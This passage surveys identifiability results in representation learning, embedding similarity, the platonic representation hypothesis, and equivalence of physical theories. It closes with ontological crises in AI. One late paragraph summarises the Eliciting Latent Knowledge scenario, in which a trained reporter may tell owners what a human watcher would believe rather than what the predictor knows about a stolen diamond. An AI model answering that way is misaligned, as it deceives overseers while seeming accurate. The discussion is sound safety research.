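Often a learner needs only a few of the concepts. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) treats a concept such as redness as a direction in the space of factors. The data are a general collection of images and several collections selected for particular concepts. Under mild assumptions, n + 2 data sets are enough to identify n concepts up to order, scale and a constant shift. Seven data sets are therefore enough for five concepts in a model with 1,000 hidden dimensions, whereas recovering the whole model would generally take on the order of 1,000.

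Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, show that many of these results rest on the same comparison. For concepts c, an attribute a and a reference attribute a₀, they define the attribute potential as

log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀).

Khemakhem and colleagues' proof uses this subtraction. If two models agree on the data for every observed attribute, the transformation between their concepts must preserve all these potentials. In one family of models, each attribute makes concepts in some direction exponentially more likely. If the observed attributes cover every direction, the models' concepts agree up to an affine map, which can include a rotation. If the attributes cover only two of three directions, this agreement is guaranteed only for the part of the concepts that lies in those two.

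Agreement on the observed attributes also does not guarantee agreement on new ones, because a model can change its prediction for an unseen attribute without affecting its other predictions. Assumptions about how attributes combine can prevent this. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no attributes and, apart from a normalising constant, the log density of the concepts is a sum of effects of single attributes and pairs of attributes. Two models that agree on the 56 combinations with at most two attributes present must then agree on all 1,024 combinations.

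Interventions on the hidden factors can also provide variation. But *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) notes that changes between environments, whatever their source, identify the factors only if the model limits what may change.

### Restricted decoders and approximate assumptions

A learner with no labels can instead restrict the decoder, for example by requiring it to be a local isometry, which preserves small distances. Equal small steps in the factors then change the picture by equal amounts. For instance, moving a white square slightly to the right on a black background changes the same number of pixels wherever the square starts. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, describe an earlier theorem that independent, non-Gaussian factors are identifiable up to order and sign if the decoder is a local isometry. The isometry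 rules out every blend of the factors except rigid ones, such as the 45-degree rotation, and linear ICA rules those out.

Real decoders won't meet such conditions exactly, and some identifiability theorems lose their practical value when their assumptions are even slightly wrong. For example, normal factors are identifiable up to a linear map if the decoder is piecewise linear. But piecewise linear functions can get arbitrarily close to a twist, which rotates each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. An exact twist leaves the distribution of normal factors unchanged, so data generated with a close approximation look almost the same as data generated with no twist. Buchholz and Schölkopf generated data with such a decoder and started a variational autoencoder at the correct solution, but training moved it away to a simple rotation.

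The result for isometries is more robust. Let Θ measure how far the true decoder is from preserving local distances. Buchholz and Schölkopf prove that a learner can find factors whose average correlation with the true ones is at least 1 − CΘ², where C doesn't depend on the decoder. If this guarantees a correlation of 0.96, halving Θ raises the guarantee to 0.99. However, the learner must choose a decoder that is as close to an isometry as possible among those that fit the data. Two learners that follow this rule will nearly agree, but a learner that doesn't can fit the same data with completely different factors.

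Two learners can also agree without finding the true factors. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) treat agreement between learners and recovery of the true factors as separate questions. If training fixes an autoencoder's reconstructions, and its decoder stretches or shrinks local distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, then the factors from two training runs match up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most a constant times √(2L + L²). Reducing L from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts this bound by only about two-thirds. The theorem needs few assumptions about the data source, and it also covers classifiers and language models. Recovering the true factors requires independent, non-Gaussian factors and a source that roughly preserves distances.

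Nelson and colleagues then applied linear ICA to the factors of a plain autoencoder. On four image data sets, the average score for how well each learned factor encoded a single true factor rose from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best specialised method. This improves on the methods in Locatello and colleagues' study, but Nelson's team used labels to choose among the trained models, so it doesn't solve the problem of finding good runs without labels.

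They also tested ICA on a large model of cell images, where the task was to detect whether a gene had been disrupted in images from batches not seen in training. For the gene MTOR, the score was 0.705 with ICA and 0.679 with a random rotation, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rotation removes no information, so the choice between equivalent sets of factors can affect how well a later learner generalises.

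Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, got less encouraging results from a simple optical experiment whose control inputs served as the known true factors. They tried methods representing several approaches, and none consistently recovered the inputs. Some methods relied on common assumptions about the decoder that the real data violated. But most also failed on a simpler synthetic version of the experiment, so false assumptions about the real system can't be the whole explanation.

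## Neural networks with nearly the same outputs

Many classifiers and language models score each possible output by comparing a list of numbers for the input with a list for the output. If two of these networks give exactly the same probabilities, and their lists are varied enough, an invertible linear map turns one network's lists into the other's. This guarantee is stronger than the one for the hidden factors of generative models with unrestricted decoders. But real networks agree only approximately, and two networks with almost identical outputs can have lists with no linear relation. In measurements, large trained networks agree somewhat about which inputs are similar, but much less about how similar they are.

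### From probabilities to embeddings

The network turns an input x into an embedding f(x), a list of M numbers. Each possible output y, such as a class label or the next word of a text, has an output vector g(y) of the same length. The score of y is the inner product f(x)·g(y), which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The network then converts the scores into probabilities:

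p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all outputs y′.

Suppose a classifier has M = 2 and the output vectors (3, 0) for cat, (0, 3) for dog, (−3, 0) for truck and (0, −3) for ship. A picture with the embedding (0.94, 0.34) gets scores of 2.82, 1.02, −2.82 and −1.02. The probabilities are about 84% for cat, 14% for dog, 0.3% for truck and 1.8% for ship.

Anyone who knows the output vectors can work back from the probabilities to the embedding. The log of the ratio of cat's probability to truck's is the difference between their scores, 5.64. This is six times the first coordinate, so the first coordinate is 0.94. The log ratio for dog and truck is 3.84, which is three times the sum of the two coordinates. The sum is therefore 1.28, and the second coordinate is 0.34.

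*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives a general version of this argument, adapted from several earlier papers. Suppose that two models, with embeddings f and f′ and output vectors g and g′, both assign the same probability to any given output for any given input.

1. Choose a reference output y₀. In the log ratio of y to y₀, the denominators cancel, which leaves f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)). The two models have the same log ratios, so this equals f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).
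2. Choose M other outputs. Make the M differences g(y) − g(y₀) the columns of a matrix L, and build L′ from the second model in the same way. The M equations then become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
3. If L is invertible, multiply both sides by the inverse of Lᵀ. This gives f(x) = A f′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ is the same for every input.
4. Choose M inputs whose embeddings in the first model are linearly independent. Since A produces these embeddings from the second model's, it must have full rank, so it is invertible too.

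A similar argument shows that the inverse transpose of A turns the second model's output vectors into the first's, if both are measured from y₀. This result is known as linear identifiability.

Steps 3 and 4 rely on the diversity condition, which requires both the embeddings and the output vectors to vary in all M dimensions. If the output vectors didn't vary in some direction, the embeddings could differ along it without affecting any probability. The condition needs at least M + 1 outputs. GPT-2, an early language model, has about 50,000 possible tokens and on the order of a thousand dimensions, so it can easily meet the condition. A classifier with ten classes and hundreds of dimensions has too few outputs to meet it.

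### Lengths, angles and earlier layers

Linear identifiability doesn't fix lengths or angles. For example, we can triple the first coordinate of every embedding and divide the first coordinate of every output vector by three. The inner product of each embedding with each output vector stays the same, so the outputs do too. But embeddings at (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, move to (3, 1) and (3, −1), which are about 37 degrees apart. The change can also alter which embeddings are nearest to one another.

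Even so, angles in language models often seem meaningful. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this comes from the training method. In its simplified model of language, each word corresponds to a combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as whether it refers to a man or a woman. Jiang and colleagues prove that, on part of the training problem and from a suitable starting point, gradient descent makes the step from "king" to "queen" point in the same direction as the step from "man" to "woman". They also argue that gradient descent tends to put independent concepts at nearly right angles. Two networks could therefore have similar angles because they were trained by the same method, even though their forecasts don't require the angles to be similar.

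An invertible linear map preserves anything a linear formula can extract from an embedding. If a weighted sum of one model's coordinates shows whether a sentence is true, some weighted sum of the other model's coordinates shows it equally well.

The theorem covers only the last step of the network. The two models can have different architectures and numbers of layers, and they may compute equivalent embeddings by different algorithms. Nielsen and colleagues say that extending their analysis to earlier layers would require identifiability results for those layers, which is an open problem.

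### Nearly equal outputs, unrelated embeddings

The proof also requires the probabilities to be exactly equal. Nielsen and colleagues show that a very small KL divergence is not enough.

To see why, we can build a second classifier from the one above by swapping the output vectors for dog and ship, rotating the embeddings of all dog and ship pictures by 180 degrees to match, and leaving the cat and truck embeddings unchanged. If the cat embeddings don't all lie along one line, no linear map turns the first set of embeddings into the second, because the only linear map that keeps the cat embeddings in place is the one that changes nothing, and the dog embeddings have moved.

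For the picture with the embedding (0.94, 0.34), both classifiers give cat a probability of 84%. The first gives dog 14% and ship 1.8%, while the second gives dog 1.8% and ship 14%. The KL divergence between these forecasts is about 0.36 bits. Lengthening all the output vectors from 3 to 18, without changing the embeddings, raises the probability of cat above 99.99% in both classifiers and lowers that of each one's second most likely class to about 0.002%. The divergence falls to about 0.0004 bits, but the embeddings are no more alike than before.

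The same thing happens for any picture whose embedding points more towards its own label than towards any other. If its embedding has length c, and the angles between it and the output vectors have cosines cos_y, the probability of the best label b is

1 / (1 + Σ exp(cρ(cos_y − cos_b))),

where ρ is the length of the output vectors and the sum runs over the other labels. Every exponent is negative, so the probability approaches 1 as ρ grows. The models still disagree about the other labels, and the size of that disagreement in log ratios grows in proportion to ρ. But KL divergence weights each log ratio by the label's probability, which shrinks exponentially.

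Nielsen and colleagues simulated pairs of this kind and measured their linear similarity by the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if an invertible linear map turns one set of embeddings into the other and 0 if the two have no linear relation. As ρ rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), while the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001.

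If each input in a data set has one correct label, two models can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss while their embeddings remain far from linearly related.

### Retraining an image classifier

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Nielsen and colleagues trained the same network ten times on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They restricted the embeddings to two dimensions, where each class forms a cluster. Cars were always next to trucks, and cats next to dogs, but other neighbours varied. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one run, and between cars and horses in another. These two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55.

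The experiment shows that equally good networks can arrange their classes differently. But the KL divergence between the two networks' outputs was about 1.1, so the outputs were not nearly the same. Two dimensions also leave little room for ten clusters. If the clusters form a ring, each has only two neighbours, and the network can't put every pair of similar classes side by side. Larger networks may be less likely to differ in this way.

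### Distances that count improbable outputs

Nielsen and colleagues then looked for a measure of distance between outputs that does guarantee similar embeddings. For each output in a chosen set, they take its log probability under each model and divide it by the standard deviation, across inputs, of the log ratio between that model's probabilities for the output and the reference output. They then calculate how much the difference between the two models' scaled values varies across inputs. Improbable outputs therefore count as much as probable ones. They make similar comparisons for the reference output and across outputs for a chosen set of inputs, add a small penalty for differences in scale, and take the largest result as the distance.

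If this distance is at most ε, and the models meet a slightly stronger diversity condition, the dissimilarity between their representations is at most 2Mε. A dissimilarity of 0 means the models' log ratios match after a rotation and a rescaling of each coordinate, and 1 means they have no linear relation. Each log ratio involves two outputs, so after rescaling, the standard deviation of the difference between the models' log ratios is at most 2ε. Combining the limits for M log ratios gives the bound √(M · M · (2ε)²) = 2Mε.

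The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand. The CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55, which gives a useless bound of 6.2. The bound also seems pessimistic, because when the researchers added noise to a model's embeddings until the distance reached about 0.25, the dissimilarity stayed below 0.1.

They also trained networks of different widths to sort points in a plane into 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes. The hidden layers had between 16 and 256 units, with 20 runs for each width, and they kept only networks that were more than 90% accurate. With six classes, 16 of the 20 narrowest networks and all 20 of the widest met this threshold. Wider networks had more similar outputs by the new measure, with less variation between runs, and their representations were more similar too. Every network had two-dimensional embeddings, so the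 results don't show what happens when the embeddings get larger.

A follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses a simpler distance. It takes the squared differences between two models' scores, after shifting each model's scores so that they average zero, adds them up over all outputs and averages over inputs. If the result is d², the mean canonical correlation between the embeddings is at least

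1 − d²/(Mμ),

where μ is the variance of one model's scores in the direction where they vary least, among the M directions that its embeddings can affect. For the cat picture, lengthening the output vectors from 3 to 18 raises the squared distance from about 8 to 300, even though the KL divergence almost vanishes.

A small KL divergence does limit this distance if both models always give every output a probability of at least some τ < 1/3. In that case, d² is at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. For a language model with 50,000 tokens, τ can't be above 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. A divergence of 0.001 would therefore guarantee, at best, that d² is below about 23,000.

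The choice of distance matters for distillation, in which a student network learns to copy a teacher's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues trained a teacher on images of birds from 33 classes, each image also labelled with one of 33 attributes, such as the colour of the crest. The teacher identified the class 91% of the time, and a linear formula predicted the attribute from its embeddings 92% of the time. Students that minimised KL divergence identified the class 93% of the time, but a linear formula predicted the attribute from their embeddings only 6% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing. For students that minimised the absolute differences between scores, the figures were 92% for the class and 75% for the attribute. Their mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.99, compared with 0.42 for the KL students.

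The students trained on scores also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so this isn't a clean comparison of students with equally good outputs. Matching scores may have been easier to optimise. Still, a student with slightly better class accuracy than its teacher had lost nearly all the linearly readable information about attributes. If the teacher's scores for unlikely outputs are mostly noise, a student that copies them also learns the noise. The researchers haven't yet tested the method on language models.

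### The platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the platonic representation hypothesis. They meant it to apply even to a vision model and a language model, which make predictions about different things. Linear identifiability can't explain agreement between such models, because they don't share an output distribution.

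Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated Huh's main test in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to 17 vision models and the matching texts to 12 language models. For each of the 204 pairs of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest similarity score.

The result depends on the similarity measure. The table includes a spanning-tree measure from a later study. The last column shows a comparison of two unrelated layers.

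| Measure | What it compares | Changes it ignores | Score expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | Best-matching weighted sums of coordinates | Any invertible linear map | Rises with the number of dimensions per sample |
| Centred kernel alignment (CKA), linear version | Similarities between all pairs of samples | Rotation and uniform scaling | Rises with the number of dimensions per sample |
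| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which ten samples are closest to each sample | Any change that keeps each sample's distances in the same order | About 1% |
| Spanning-tree overlap | Which links form the shortest network joining all samples | Any change that keeps all distances in the same order | About 0.2% |

Two models with identical outputs can get a low score on every measure except the first, because the others are sensitive to stretching. A low CKA score therefore doesn't show that two models' outputs differ. The first measure can give a high score to unrelated embeddings, because a linear map can usually match any two sets exactly, even random ones, if there are at least as many dimensions as samples. This hardly affects the CIFAR-10 comparison, which had two dimensions and thousands of images, but the models in Huh's test had up to eight dimensions per sample.

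### Correcting for chance

Gröger and colleagues found two reasons larger models can appear more similar even if they share nothing. Wider models have more dimensions, which raises the CKA score expected by chance. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so the highest score among those pairs also tends to be higher by chance. Two 30-layer models have 900 such pairs, while two 10-layer models have 100.

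To correct for both, the researchers shuffled the texts so that each image had the wrong one, then recalculated the highest score over all pairs of layers. They repeated this many times and set the new zero at the score that only 5% of the results exceeded. If that threshold is 0.25, for example, a raw score of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.20.

After this correction, most of the evidence for convergence in overall geometry disappeared. The correlation between a language model's capability and its linear CKA score with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which compares two sets of points after rotating one to fit the other, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mutual nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85, so more capable models do agree more about which samples are neighbours. But a version of CKA that is sensitive to distances between nearby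 samples showed no agreement above chance. Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, that models converge only on neighbourhood relationships.

### Neighbours, trees and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once, because mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The paper therefore adds a measure that is meant to be global but ignores exact distances. For each model, it joins all 1,024 samples using the 1,023 links with the smallest total length (a minimum spanning tree), then counts how many links two models' trees share.

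With the same correction for chance, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than expected, and the overlap generally rose with model size. Across the pairs, this overlap had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the mutual nearest-neighbour score. You et al. conclude that models also converge on global relationships.

That conclusion seems too strong, because the two measures overlap by construction. If all distances differ, a minimum spanning tree includes the link between each sample and its nearest neighbour, so at least 512 of the 1,023 links must join nearest neighbours. A high correlation between the measures would therefore be likely even if the models agreed only locally. A better test would count only the links that join distant clusters.

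The results on distance don't depend on this. You and your colleagues put both models' distances on a common scale, then gave each shared neighbour or link less weight if the two models disagreed about its length. At a moderate setting, where a 10% difference in length reduces the weight to about 39%, the neighbour score kept 39% of its original value and the tree score 35%. At a setting ten times stricter, both kept about 6%. A stricter rule inevitably lowers the scores, so it matters more that the advantage of larger models also shrank. The same pattern appeared with a different distance measure and in 143 pairs of video and language models.

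It is still unclear why models agree about neighbours at all. Some of the vision models were versions of CLIP, which learns from images with captions, so they could have learned the structure of language directly from the captions. But others learned from images alone, and they also agreed with every language model more than chance would predict.

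## Physical theories with the same predictions

Two physical theories can agree on everything anyone could measure and still have different ontologies, meaning different lists of the things and quantities that exist. Physicists write their theories out in full, so philosophers can often prove that two theories make the same predictions and then test whether they are one theory in different words. Different tests give conflicting results even for Newton's theory of gravity.

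### Absolute rest

Newton believed in an absolute state of rest. Suppose one physicist thinks a laboratory is at absolute rest and another thinks it is moving east at 10 m/s. A 2 kg trolley rolls east across the laboratory at 3 m/s and sticks to a stationary 1 kg trolley. The first physicist divides a momentum of 6 kg·m/s by 3 kg and predicts that the pair will move at 2 m/s. The second calculates (2 × 13 + 1 × 10)/3, or 12 m/s, which is again 2 m/s relative to the laboratory. They will agree about every other mechanical experiment too, because Newton's laws relate forces to accelerations, and adding the same velocity to everything leaves accelerations unchanged.

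The physicists agree on all the masses, forces and relative motions, and disagree only about what is at rest. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, reports an overwhelming modern consensus that absolute rest is superfluous. It plays no part in deriving predictions, and because the laws treat all constant velocities alike, no evidence can favour one candidate for absolute rest over another.

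### Gravity as a force or as curved spacetime

In the usual version of Newton's theory, spacetime is flat and gravity is a force. Mass of density ρ produces a gravitational potential φ, and bodies accelerate down its slope:

∇²φ = 4πGρ, acceleration = −∇φ.

In the 1920s, Élie Cartan and Kurt Friedrichs found a version of Newtonian gravity without a gravitational force, now called Newton–Cartan theory. In this version, mass curves spacetime and a falling body follows the straightest available path through it, so a thrown ball is not accelerating. The two theories predict the same paths for falling bodies from the same distribution of mass, so no observation of those paths could distinguish them. Mercury's orbit is evidence against both, since it fits general relativity better than it fits Newton's predictions.

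Weatherall (2014), in *Are Newtonian Gravitation and Geometrized Newtonian Gravitation Theoretically Equivalent?*, presents two results by Andrzej Trautman on translating between the force theory and the curvature theory. Every model of the force theory corresponds to exactly one model of the curvature theory with the same masses and paths. Every model of the curvature theory that meets certain conditions corresponds to at least one model of the force theory, and usually to many.

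For example, two force models can describe the same cluster of stars with nothing else nearby. In one, the centre of the cluster moves at a constant velocity. In the other, an extra uniform field accelerates every star north at 1 m/s². The stars and any instruments among them fall together, so nobody there could detect the field. The extra field adds a term to φ that varies linearly along one direction. That term's second derivatives in space are zero, so the equation for ρ still holds. Both force models correspond to the same curvature model, in which there is no fact about whether the cluster is "really" accelerating.

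### Bohm and Everett

An electron enters a device that sends it to a left or right detector, with a 50% chance of each. Quantum mechanics describes the electron with a wave function, which after the measurement has one part in which the left detector clicked and another in which the right one did. In textbook versions of the theory, the wave function then collapses to one of these parts.

David Bohm and Hugh Everett each proposed a theory without the collapse. In Bohm's 1952 theory, the electron always has a definite position and the wave guides it. The electron's exact starting position determines which detector clicks, and the other part of the wave continues without a particle in it. In Everett's 1957 theory, only the wave exists. Both detectors click, on separate branches of the wave, and each branch contains an experimenter who sees one click.

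The theories share the wave function and the equation that governs it. Both also predict the 50%, but they explain it differently. Bohm's theory assumes that the particles' starting positions follow a distribution fixed by the wave function. Everett's followers try to derive probabilities from the weights of the branches, though critics dispute these derivations. If the particles started with some other distribution, Bohm's theory would predict different frequencies, which an experiment could in principle reveal. With the assumed distribution, no experiment can distinguish the theories.

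*Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (Weatherall, 2018) explains that the case for Bohm's agreement with standard quantum theory treats every measurement as ultimately a measurement of position and relies on assumptions about which instruments are possible. Norton adds that Bohm's theory and a theory with collapse aren't strictly equivalent, because the empty part of the wave has a tiny chance of affecting the particle later. Bohm compared this to the chance of a kettle freezing on a fire. Norton points out that someone could once have dismissed the differences between thermodynamics and the kinetic theory of heat in the same way, yet physicists later observed them. Observing the empty part of the wave affect the particle would count against collapse, but it would not help physicists choose between Bohm's theory and Everett's.

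### Quine's question

In *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, Quine (1975) argued that hypotheses imply observations but not vice versa, so other hypotheses could surely have the same observable consequences. If so, even a complete record of observations might leave scientists with a choice of theories.

But swapping two words in a theory is enough to produce an apparent rival. Quine's example swaps "electron" and "molecule" throughout modern science. The new theory says "molecules are negatively charged and much lighter than electrons", which contradicts the old one, but only the words have changed. Quine therefore counts two formulations as the same theory if they have the same empirical content and some reinterpretation of the terms turns one into a logical equivalent of the other. In his example, the reinterpretation reads "electron" as "molecule" and vice versa. A genuine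 rival would make the same predictions but have no such reinterpretation.

Barrett and Halvorson, in *Glymour and Quine on Theoretical Equivalence*, show that this test is too weak. Suppose that in one theory exactly one thing exists and it is red, and in another exactly one thing exists and it is red and round. Reading "red" as "red and round" turns the smaller theory into the larger one, so they pass, although only the larger theory settles whether the thing is round. The result can also depend on which theory one starts from. Barrett and Halvorson instead require translations in both directions, such that translating a statement there and back gives something equivalent to the original.

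### Two replies

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin replied to the argument from equivalent theories in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991). A theory usually yields predictions only with auxiliary assumptions, such as assumptions about how instruments work. When these assumptions change, theories that once made the same predictions may start to make different ones. For example, nineteenth-century physicists expected light to travel at a fixed speed through an ether. If the ether is at absolute rest, measuring the speed of light in different directions should reveal how fast a laboratory is moving. Experiments found no such effect, so theories that differ only about what is at absolute rest still made the same predictions, but nobody could have known this from mechanics alone.

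This reply shows that a tie between theories may be temporary, but not that evidence must eventually break it. Quine could also apply his argument to complete systems that already include every auxiliary assumption, which might leave no auxiliary assumptions to change.

Laudan and Leplin also deny that theories with the same observable consequences must be equally well supported. Norton's example is a geology in which the world began in 4004 BC, complete with its fossils. The fossils surely support an ancient Earth better. A Bayesian would attribute this difference to the priors, since both hypotheses predict exactly the same fossils. A good reason to give the young Earth a low prior is that its description has to include all of ordinary geology, to specify which fossils existed at the start, and then add a date.

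Norton's main reply is that if someone can prove in a journal article that two theories make the same predictions, they may well be one theory. A manageable proof has to describe the observable consequences of both theories, and it will almost certainly use their central concepts. The proof is likely to work only if those concepts are closely related. If one theory contains something with no counterpart in the other, it isn't needed for the predictions, so it is a good candidate for removal. Norton thinks this applies to absolute rest and to the force theory's standard of unaccelerated motion. A critic could say the same of Bohm's particle positions, but Norton takes no side in that debate.

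*The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination* (Frost-Arnold and Magnus 2010) discusses an argument, adapted from Norton's, that when rival theories make the same predictions, it is presumptively always right to treat them as one theory. That seems too strong. A one-line proof shows that the no-effect and reversal models of a medical treatment agree about every trial, yet they disagree about whether the treatment killed a particular patient. Norton could answer that the models aren't fully equivalent, because measuring each patient's hidden coin would distinguish them. But if nobody knew how to measure it, the models would look just like a pair that differs only in superfluous structure.

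The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* point out that there is no general guarantee of finding a formulation that keeps what rival theories share and removes the extra structure. This can be done for Newtonian mechanics, which works well without absolute rest. Bohm's and Everett's versions of quantum mechanics share the wave function, but keeping only that gives Everett's theory, which a follower of Bohm would hardly accept as common ground.

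### Formal tests of equivalence

Clark Glymour proposed a stricter test than Quine's, called definitional equivalence. Two theories are equivalent in this sense if, once each is extended with definitions of the other's terms, they have the same consequences. For example, one theory of ordering might use "less than" and another "less than or equal to". Each relation can be defined from the other using "equal to", so the theories pass. Quine's swapped theories pass only if the terms in one are renamed first, because otherwise the extended theories contradict each other about electrons.

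Definitions can introduce new properties of existing objects, but not new kinds of objects. Barrett and Halvorson (2015), in *Morita Equivalence*, consider this restriction too strict, because one can write Euclidean geometry with only points or only lines. Morita equivalence also allows definitions of new kinds of objects. For instance, one can define a line as a pair of distinct points, counting pairs on the same line as the same object. Both tests were designed for theories in first-order logic, which few physical theories use.

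Categorical equivalence is easier to apply to physics. It represents a theory by its models and by "arrows" between them, which are maps that preserve everything the theory treats as real. A translation between two theories must then meet three conditions:

- It must reach every model of the second theory, or one isomorphic to it.
- Arrows between any two models must match the arrows between their translations one to one.
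- The translation must preserve empirical content.

Barrett and Halvorson proved that, for first-order theories, definitional equivalence implies Morita equivalence, which implies categorical equivalence, and that neither converse is true. They consider categorical equivalence too liberal a standard.

The two theories of gravity aren't equivalent by Glymour's test, because a curvature model doesn't determine a unique force model. Weatherall objects that, by the same reasoning, two formulations of electromagnetism that physicists use interchangeably wouldn't be equivalent either. The electric and magnetic fields don't determine a unique potential, because adding 100 volts to the potential everywhere leaves the fields unchanged, and physicists don't regard the added voltage as a real difference.

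On a literal reading of Newton's potential, the two models of the star cluster describe different situations. On a relaxed reading, they describe the same situation, so there is an arrow from one to the other. The table gives Weatherall's verdicts on how each reading compares with the curvature theory.

| Test | Literal reading | Relaxed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Glymour's test, adapted to physics | Not equivalent | Not equivalent |
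| Exact one-to-one match between categories | Not equivalent | Not equivalent |
| Categorical equivalence | Not equivalent | Equivalent |

On the literal reading, the translation fails the condition on arrows. It turns both star-cluster models into the same curvature model, which has an arrow to itself, but no corresponding arrow joins the two original models. The relaxed reading adds the missing arrow. The translation still fails the stricter tests because several models of the force theory correspond to one model of the curvature theory. If each such group were counted as a single model, the theories would pass the exact-match test too.

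Weatherall leans towards the relaxed reading. In a universe filled evenly with matter, we can equally well treat any galaxy as unaccelerated and the rest as falling towards it, and the literal reading leads to contradictions. But if all the matter lies within a limited region and the field fades to zero far away, there can be no extra uniform field, and the theories are equivalent on either reading. On the relaxed reading, calling spacetime flat is also misleading, because the theory has a standard of rotation but no longer has a standard of unaccelerated motion that could conflict with the curvature theory's.

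The relaxed reading has no obvious counterpart for Bohm and Everett. A wave function doesn't determine the positions of Bohm's particles, so the translation from Everett's theory to Bohm's isn't unique. But two models of Bohm's theory with the same wave function can differ in which detector clicks, and a follower of Bohm can't ignore that difference.

Formal tests also need an account of what a theory's terms refer to. Lawrence Sklar made this objection to Glymour, and Weatherall illustrates it with the mathematics of Brownian motion, which describes pollen in water and can also describe share prices. Replacing "position" with "price" translates one theory into the other, but they are not the same theory. *Dualities in Physics* (2025) notes that Glymour offered his test only as a necessary condition for equivalence. Kevin Coffey goes further and holds that equivalence depends on how people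 interpret theories, which no formal test can settle.

String theory provides a harder case in T-duality, which relates a theory in which space is closed with radius R to one in which the radius is 1/R, in suitable units. Weatherall reports that Dean Rickles sees the two theories as descriptions of one structure, while Jeremy Butterfield holds that they can contradict each other, since R and 1/R are different radii. The choice of test therefore depends partly on a prior view of what the theories are about. The tests still help locate a disagreement, which for gravity is about whether an undetectable uniform field is a real difference.

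### Goals and concepts after a change of ontology

A similar problem arises in AI when an agent replaces its model of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that learns classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic objects, its goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

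He proposes translating states of the new model into states of the old one and then applying the old goal. He considers models with finitely many hidden states and looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other. Each simulation translates a state into the other model, predicts the result of an action there and translates the result back. The best maps minimise the KL divergence between these predictions and those of the model being simulated, summed over actions and observations.

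De Blanc tested this on an agent whose model of the world is a corridor of four squares and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then learns that there are five squares. The best map from ten runs sent the new right-hand end to the old one and split the new middle square almost equally between the two old middle squares. The agent's goal therefore stayed at the right-hand end.

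This result is sensible, but the ends are easy because the agent can see when it reaches one. If the goal had been to stand on the second square from the left, the translated goal would have assigned a value of 1 to the new second square and about 0.5 to the middle square. Whether standing in the middle counts as half a success depends on why someone wanted the agent on the second square. The maps also lose information, since translating the new middle square to the old model and back returns it only 28% of the time.

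In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu studied the mismatch between a person's ontology and a model's in their report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that predicts what cameras in a vault will show. Its owners want to know whether a diamond is still there, so they train a "reporter" to answer questions using the predictor's internal state. One possible reporter translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. Another gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. The two give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, but they differ if a thief fools the cameras well enough. Training on cases that people can check therefore doesn't determine which reporter the owners will get.

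Examples from physics help show which goals and concepts can survive a change of ontology. Temperature has a counterpart in quantum physics, so a thermostat's goal can be carried over. The goal of bringing a probe to absolute rest cannot, because no state of the probe counts as absolute rest in modern mechanics. Theorems about translating latent variables give conditions under which a concept must have a counterpart.

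However, the analogy with equivalent theories is limited. The two theories of gravity make the same predictions, whereas an agent usually changes its model because the new one predicts better. Physicists also have both theories written down, while a network's ontology, if it has a definite one, has to be inferred from its activations and behaviour. And unlike absolute rest, the diamond's presence can be checked, because someone could open the vault and look. The two reporters agree only on the cases people have checked, so better checks could tell them apart.

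## Neural networks that learn physics and arithmetic

Planetary motion and modular arithmetic are useful for studying how trained networks make their predictions, because people already know laws and algorithms that give the right answers. In both cases, networks that predict equally well can work in different ways, though how different they seem depends heavily on the test used to compare them.

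### One orbit and two laws

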